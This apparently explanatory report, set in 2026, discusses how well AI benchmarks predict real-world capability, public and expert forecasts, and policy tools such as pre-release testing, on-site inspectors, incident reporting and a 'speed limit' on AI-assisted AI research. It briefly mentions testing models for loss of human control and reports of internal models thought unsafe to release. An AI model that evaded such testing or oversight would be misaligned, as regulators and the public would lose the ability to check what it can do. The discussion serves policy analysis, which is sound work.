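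| Check | If the capability is awaiting deployment | If the score does not transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model on problems written after its training ended | The score holds up | The score falls |
| Ask people who do the work to grade the results | They accept most of what passed the test | They reject much of it |
| Remove obstacles, such as poor software or a limit of one attempt | The model soon becomes more useful | Little changes |
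| Give workers a newer model with a higher score | They work faster or better | They work about as before |

Mathematics passed the first check, because the open problems had no published solutions. SWE-Bench Verified failed it, and the maintainers' reviews showed that it failed the second check too. METR's review study left the third check open, because the agents could not respond to the maintainers' comments. Chinese online sellers passed a version of that check when their platform built AI into software they already used and their sales rose by half. METR's pilot passed the fourth check for a task with a measurable goal.

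If a capability exists but has not yet been deployed, the benchmark trend gives an idea of what products will be able to do, and the forecaster mainly needs to estimate the delay. Use may rise suddenly when an obstacle disappears, because several years of improvement become available at once.

If a score does not transfer fully, a fixed discount matters less than it may seem. Suppose AI can handle real tasks only a fraction f as long as those in its tests, and the length of test tasks doubles every D months. Real work then lags behind the test results by

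D × log₂(1/f) months

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, discounting test results by half delays a forecast by 3.6 months, and discounting them by nine-tenths delays it by about a year. As with a delay in release, the discount distorts the estimated rate of progress only if it grows. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 3.6 months on tests but every year in real work, it would grow about 100-fold on tests in two years and fourfold in real work. A forecast based on the tests would then be about 25 times too high.

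Nobody has measured open-ended work for long enough to know which case is closer to the truth. METR's review study found only weak signs of a widening gap, and the two research experiments each compared models released within a few months of each other. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly. If grades rise with each new model, the "growing chasm" they describe will look more like a delay.

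Most jobs mix checkable and open-ended work, and the slower part limits the whole. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point about AI research with *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share p of a job s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of a programmer's work is checkable. If AI does that part ten times as fast, the whole job goes 2.2 times as fast. If a later model does it 100 times as fast, the whole job goes only 2.5 times as fast, so the programmer would hardly notice the tenfold improvement. But if AI then also doubled the speed of the open-ended 40%, the whole job would go almost five times as fast. A forecaster who wants to predict effects on such a job should watch how well AI does the open-ended part, even if its scores on the rest are rising much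 faster.

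## What do the public and policymakers misjudge, and what could correct it?

Americans expect slower AI progress than specialists do, although most specialists have also underestimated it. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its LEAP panel in the spring of 2026, the public's median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks was seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'. The public had also barely changed its view of AI's importance in nine months.

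The panel's first three surveys, in 2025, found a similar gap. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. The table compares some of LEAP's forecasts with later figures.

| Forecast | Public | Experts | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2037 | 2030 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Share of forecasters who expected AI to master FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 6% | 23% | Best score of 94% in September 2026 |
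| Share of US work hours that AI assists in 2030 | 10% | 18% | 6.3% in spring 2026 |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2030 | 12% | 20% | 0.27% at the end of 2024 |

Both groups were badly wrong about FrontierMath, and the public was further off. The public's forecast for AI's share of work hours may also prove too low. From the spring of 2026, that share would have to grow by only about 12% a year, less than half its recent pace, to reach 10% by mid-2030.

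Experts can be wrong too, so the gap between public and expert forecasts does not measure the public's error. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts have no track record of predicting human-level AI and disagree widely. About a year before AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. LEAP draws its public panel largely from active participants in earlier research, so a typical American may follow AI less closely than these forecasters do.

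The public is also less optimistic about AI's benefits. In the spring survey, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. So people who expect AI to improve slowly may still want strict rules for it.

### What the polls ask

Most polls measure whether people like or fear AI, which is weak evidence of how capable they think it is. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which 64% chose "too fast". People could give that answer whether they think AI improves a little each year or know that METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months.

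Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, came closer to asking what people expect. In their national poll of May 2026, 18% said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine, 45% expected it to do so within five years, and 16% thought it would never affect them significantly. Respondents were predicting AI's place in daily life, and they could be right without knowing what the best models can do.

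A question about capability can also be out of date. On November 21, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked whether AI would be able to solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. OpenAI had published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem two months earlier. A "yes" could come from someone who had read that news or from someone who expected such a result in 2050. Pollsters who want to know whether the public has noticed a gain should ask whether AI has already done a particular thing. They should also include a few things it has not done, to catch people who say yes to everything.

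In the survey behind *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most people who used no generative AI tools had a negative opinion of the technology's capabilities, while casual and proficient users were overwhelmingly positive. Only 6.5% of participants were non-users, however. People who think little of AI also have less reason to try it, so the survey can't show whether using AI improves people's opinion of it or a good opinion leads them to use it.

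A higher opinion of AI is also not always more accurate. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial used AI for real work and thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Frequent use doesn't teach people much about the technology either. In April 2026, YouGov found that 41% of daily AI users knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model", the kind of system behind chatbots, compared with 34% of Americans overall.

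Heavy AI users differ from other adults in whom they trust. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 18% of American adults used AI several times a day. Of these heavy users, 44% trusted the chief executives of AI companies to make decisions about AI, and 34% trusted Congress. Among all adults, 13% trusted the executives "a lot" and 34% did not trust them at all. If AI companies exaggerate, heavy users may be the easiest to mislead.

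Specialists also misjudge the public. According to EMARKETER's *Experts miscalculate consumers’ AI trust and use*, which draws on Pew data, 79% of AI specialists thought consumers used AI several times a day, but only 27% of consumers said they did. Some of the rest may have used AI without noticing, for example inside a search engine. People who work with AI all day probably also forget how unusual that is.

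### Little direct evidence about officials

Nobody on the LEAP panel speaks for legislators. Its policy specialists come mostly from think tanks and research groups such as Brookings and RAND. Officials' own statements are hard to score because they rarely include a date or a probability. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on September 4, the signatories asked AI companies to agree on a way of pacing development that outsiders could verify, and gave the speed of developments as a reason. The letter shows that some people in state politics thought AI was moving fast, but not how fast they thought it was moving.

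In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes that people who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw "a much more mundane technology", like a consumer app or cryptocurrency, and that he found it hard to persuade most policymakers to act. His account suggests that governments also underestimated gains they couldn't see. But he wanted officials to adopt his proposals, and they may have understood his forecast and turned him down because of the cost or because they doubted his motives.

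The US government changed its position as more evidence became public. In late 2025, President Trump signed an order to curtail state AI laws. By June 2026, a new executive order had given the federal government a somewhat larger role. Amodei credited the general shift among policymakers to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed security experts. On September 16, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, still criticised Trump for saying that no regulation was needed. On September 29, AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

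Better information may have caused some of this, but other events may have contributed. Several heads of AI companies had publicly asked for a slowdown two weeks before the accord, and congressional elections were due in November. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that politicians were coming to see AI leaders as a "monumental political liability", which gives officials a reason to change their tone whatever they believe about the technology. If evidence was the cause, officials with early access to the models should have changed their minds before colleagues without it, but nobody has published a comparison of the two groups.

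### Acting too late and acting on claims nobody can check

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". Rules made before the evidence is clear may be ineffective and hard to remove, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Amodei cites an older version, the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily.

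A recent case in cryptography illustrates the harm of acting late. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic disclosed a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, which should protect private data for decades. Unreleased Claude models had found the attack. It needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. Anyone choosing an encryption method that autumn would have wanted to know about the attack, but could not have learned of it from any product on sale.

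The opposite mistake is to base laws on claims that outsiders cannot test. VandeHei and Allen also describe reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be released safely. Officials should know if the employees are right, but a ban based on a mistaken opinion would needlessly keep useful products from people. Bad evidence can reach lawmakers' advisers, as the discredited MIT study of materials scientists apparently did.

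An invented example shows how much it can be worth to check a company's warning about a hidden ability. Suppose a strict rule would cost society 10 units in lost products but prevent a loss of 30 units if the warning is true. Without further evidence, the rule is worthwhile only if the warning has more than a one-in-three chance of being true. Officials who put the chance at 30% would do nothing and face an average loss of 9 units. With a perfect test, they would impose the rule only when the warning was true, which would cut the average loss to 3 units. The test would therefore be worth up to 6 units. A test that missed a real danger one time in five but never gave a false alarm would still be worth up to 4.8.

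For officials who give the same warning only a 5% chance of being right, the perfect test is worth just 1 unit. People who greatly underestimate AI therefore see little reason to pay for the evidence that would correct them. This is a reason to make tests routine, so that they take place even when nobody is worried.

Some precautions are worth taking even if nobody knows exactly what the models can do. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out, alongside duties for developers. Better disease monitoring would help against natural outbreaks even if the company's fears about AI turned out exaggerated.

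### Testing before release

In June 2026 Amodei proposed that a qualified outside body test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control and the automation of AI research. Government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. He thought Trump's executive order should have made such tests mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

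A mandatory test can still be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools. It also suggested that, with roughly five leading companies, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers.

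It is easy to underestimate how many people are needed to test new AI models. If five companies each released a model every two months, as Anthropic did between June and August 2026, they would release 30 a year. A team that needs a month for each model can test 12 a year. Two teams could test 24, so six models a year would reach the public untested without any company breaking a rule.

Thresholds based on computing power also take no account of better methods. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below California's limit. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability sixfold each year, a model trained just under a fixed limit next year will be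 as capable as one trained with six times the limit today. A law can avoid this by basing its threshold on what a model can do, but then somebody has to test the model to find out whether the law applies.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills with the EU's law and companies' voluntary rules. It finds that they broadly agree on the outline of regulation but disagree over definitions and scope, details that have often held up legislation.

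### Reports on models that companies keep to themselves

Tests before release come too late to reveal models that a company uses only internally. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei calls for federal law to go further. According to Parekh (2026), a former Goldman Sachs analyst who writes the newsletter *AI*, companies would assess every frontier model when its training or internal use began. They would disclose serious incidents publicly and give the sensitive details to regulators or independent evaluators.

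Evaluators would also work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Parekh compares this to bank supervision, in which examiners work on site. The arrangement could solve part of the problem with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic, because an examiner who reports to a government agency can pass on the figures without publishing them. The public would still depend on a summary, but the examiner could certify that a company's public numbers agree with its private ones.

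Reporting duties work only if companies know what they must report. Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the duty depends on one unclear definition. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. It also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. An official who counted only reported incidents would underestimate how many there were.

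### Measuring how much AI contributes to AI research

A published figure for AI's share of AI research would help forecasters tell a one-time improvement in training from a process in which each improvement helps produce the next. Companies describe AI's contribution in their own terms. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest jump in its Gemini models. Nobody can compare that claim with Anthropic's figures without a common measure.

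METR's pilot experiment in November suggests what such a measure could look like. Each company would give the same research task to two randomly chosen groups of staff, one using its newest internal model and the other using an older model that is the same at every company. It would then publish how many hours each group needed. To cover open-ended work, the companies would add a second task, and outside experts would grade the results without knowing which model each group had used. The companies would not have to reveal their methods, although rivals could learn something from the size of the speed-up.

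Amodei also wants a "speed limit", a period in which a company may not use a new frontier model to help build its successors. He suggested 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors. If models come two months apart and work on each cannot start until its predecessor is available, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about a quarter, and a 90-day wait would make it 2.5 times as long. The real effect would be smaller, because companies work on several generations at once and can keep using older models.

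The wait would also give outside evaluators time to examine a model before it influenced the next one. Two weeks is enough for standard tests but hardly enough for a careful trial with human participants.

### Better counts of who uses AI

Current surveys disagree partly because people do not report their AI use accurately. In the experiments behind *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when given the task. More than a fifth used AI to work out which day comes two days after Monday. People may behave differently at work, but these results suggest that surveys miss a good deal of casual use.

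A statistical agency could correct for underreported AI use by asking a smaller group for permission to check their answers against software records. Suppose 40% of people in the main survey say they used AI last week and, according to the records, a quarter of those in the smaller group who said no had used it. The corrected figure is 40% plus a quarter of 60%, or 55%.

Frequent surveys also matter. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that, in polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos, the share of American adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. An annual survey might have recorded that rise a year late. Amodei argues that governments should expand their statistics to track jobs that AI displaces, because companies such as Anthropic can see only what their own customers do.

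Counting users, even perfectly, would show little about capability. Surveys would reveal more if they also asked which model people used, whether they paid for it, and how long their largest AI task of the week would have taken without AI. Asking the last question every quarter would give analysts a rough time horizon for ordinary work, which they could compare with METR's.

### Who benefits from the rules

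David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Sacks argued that audits and resident evaluators are fixed costs, which large companies can absorb and small ones can't. He added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

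He is right about costs. If an audit cost $5 million, that would equal 0.05% of the nearly $10 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, but half the budget of a start-up with $10 million. However, a start-up of that size is not training a frontier model, and Amodei's five principles concern frontier models. The objection would be stronger if lawmakers extended the rules to small models. Some safety advocates want more attention on small models because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

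Critics who favour regulation also distrust Anthropic's role. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it. Noah wants regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Slowing every company can protect the leader, and talk of dangerously capable models can attract investors.

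Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and, according to Constantin, is moving more than 100 additional technical staff from improving models to safety and security work. These sacrifices are some evidence that it is sincere, though a company can believe in a policy that also benefits it. OpenAI published its own essay the same day. According to Parekh, the essay calls for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but gives government no role in enforcing them. Amodei wants a government agency that could stop a training run, which Parekh describes as close to a licence to train.

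The case for an agency with that power depends heavily on whether the companies' warnings are accurate, but the case for testing and disclosure does not. Inspectors will find out whether companies are exaggerating their hidden progress or playing it down, as Anthropic did slightly in its public risk report in August. Officials who distrust Amodei therefore have as much reason to want inspectors in his company as officials who believe him, provided he does not choose the inspectors.

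Legislation has moved more slowly than the models. VandeHei and Allen noted that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, published in September. If the time horizon of the best systems doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 in eleven weeks. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill, but it would need the president's signature.

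Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states demand more in most areas. If Congress overrode state laws without requiring reports itself, California officials could stop receiving summaries of the risks from models that companies use only internally.
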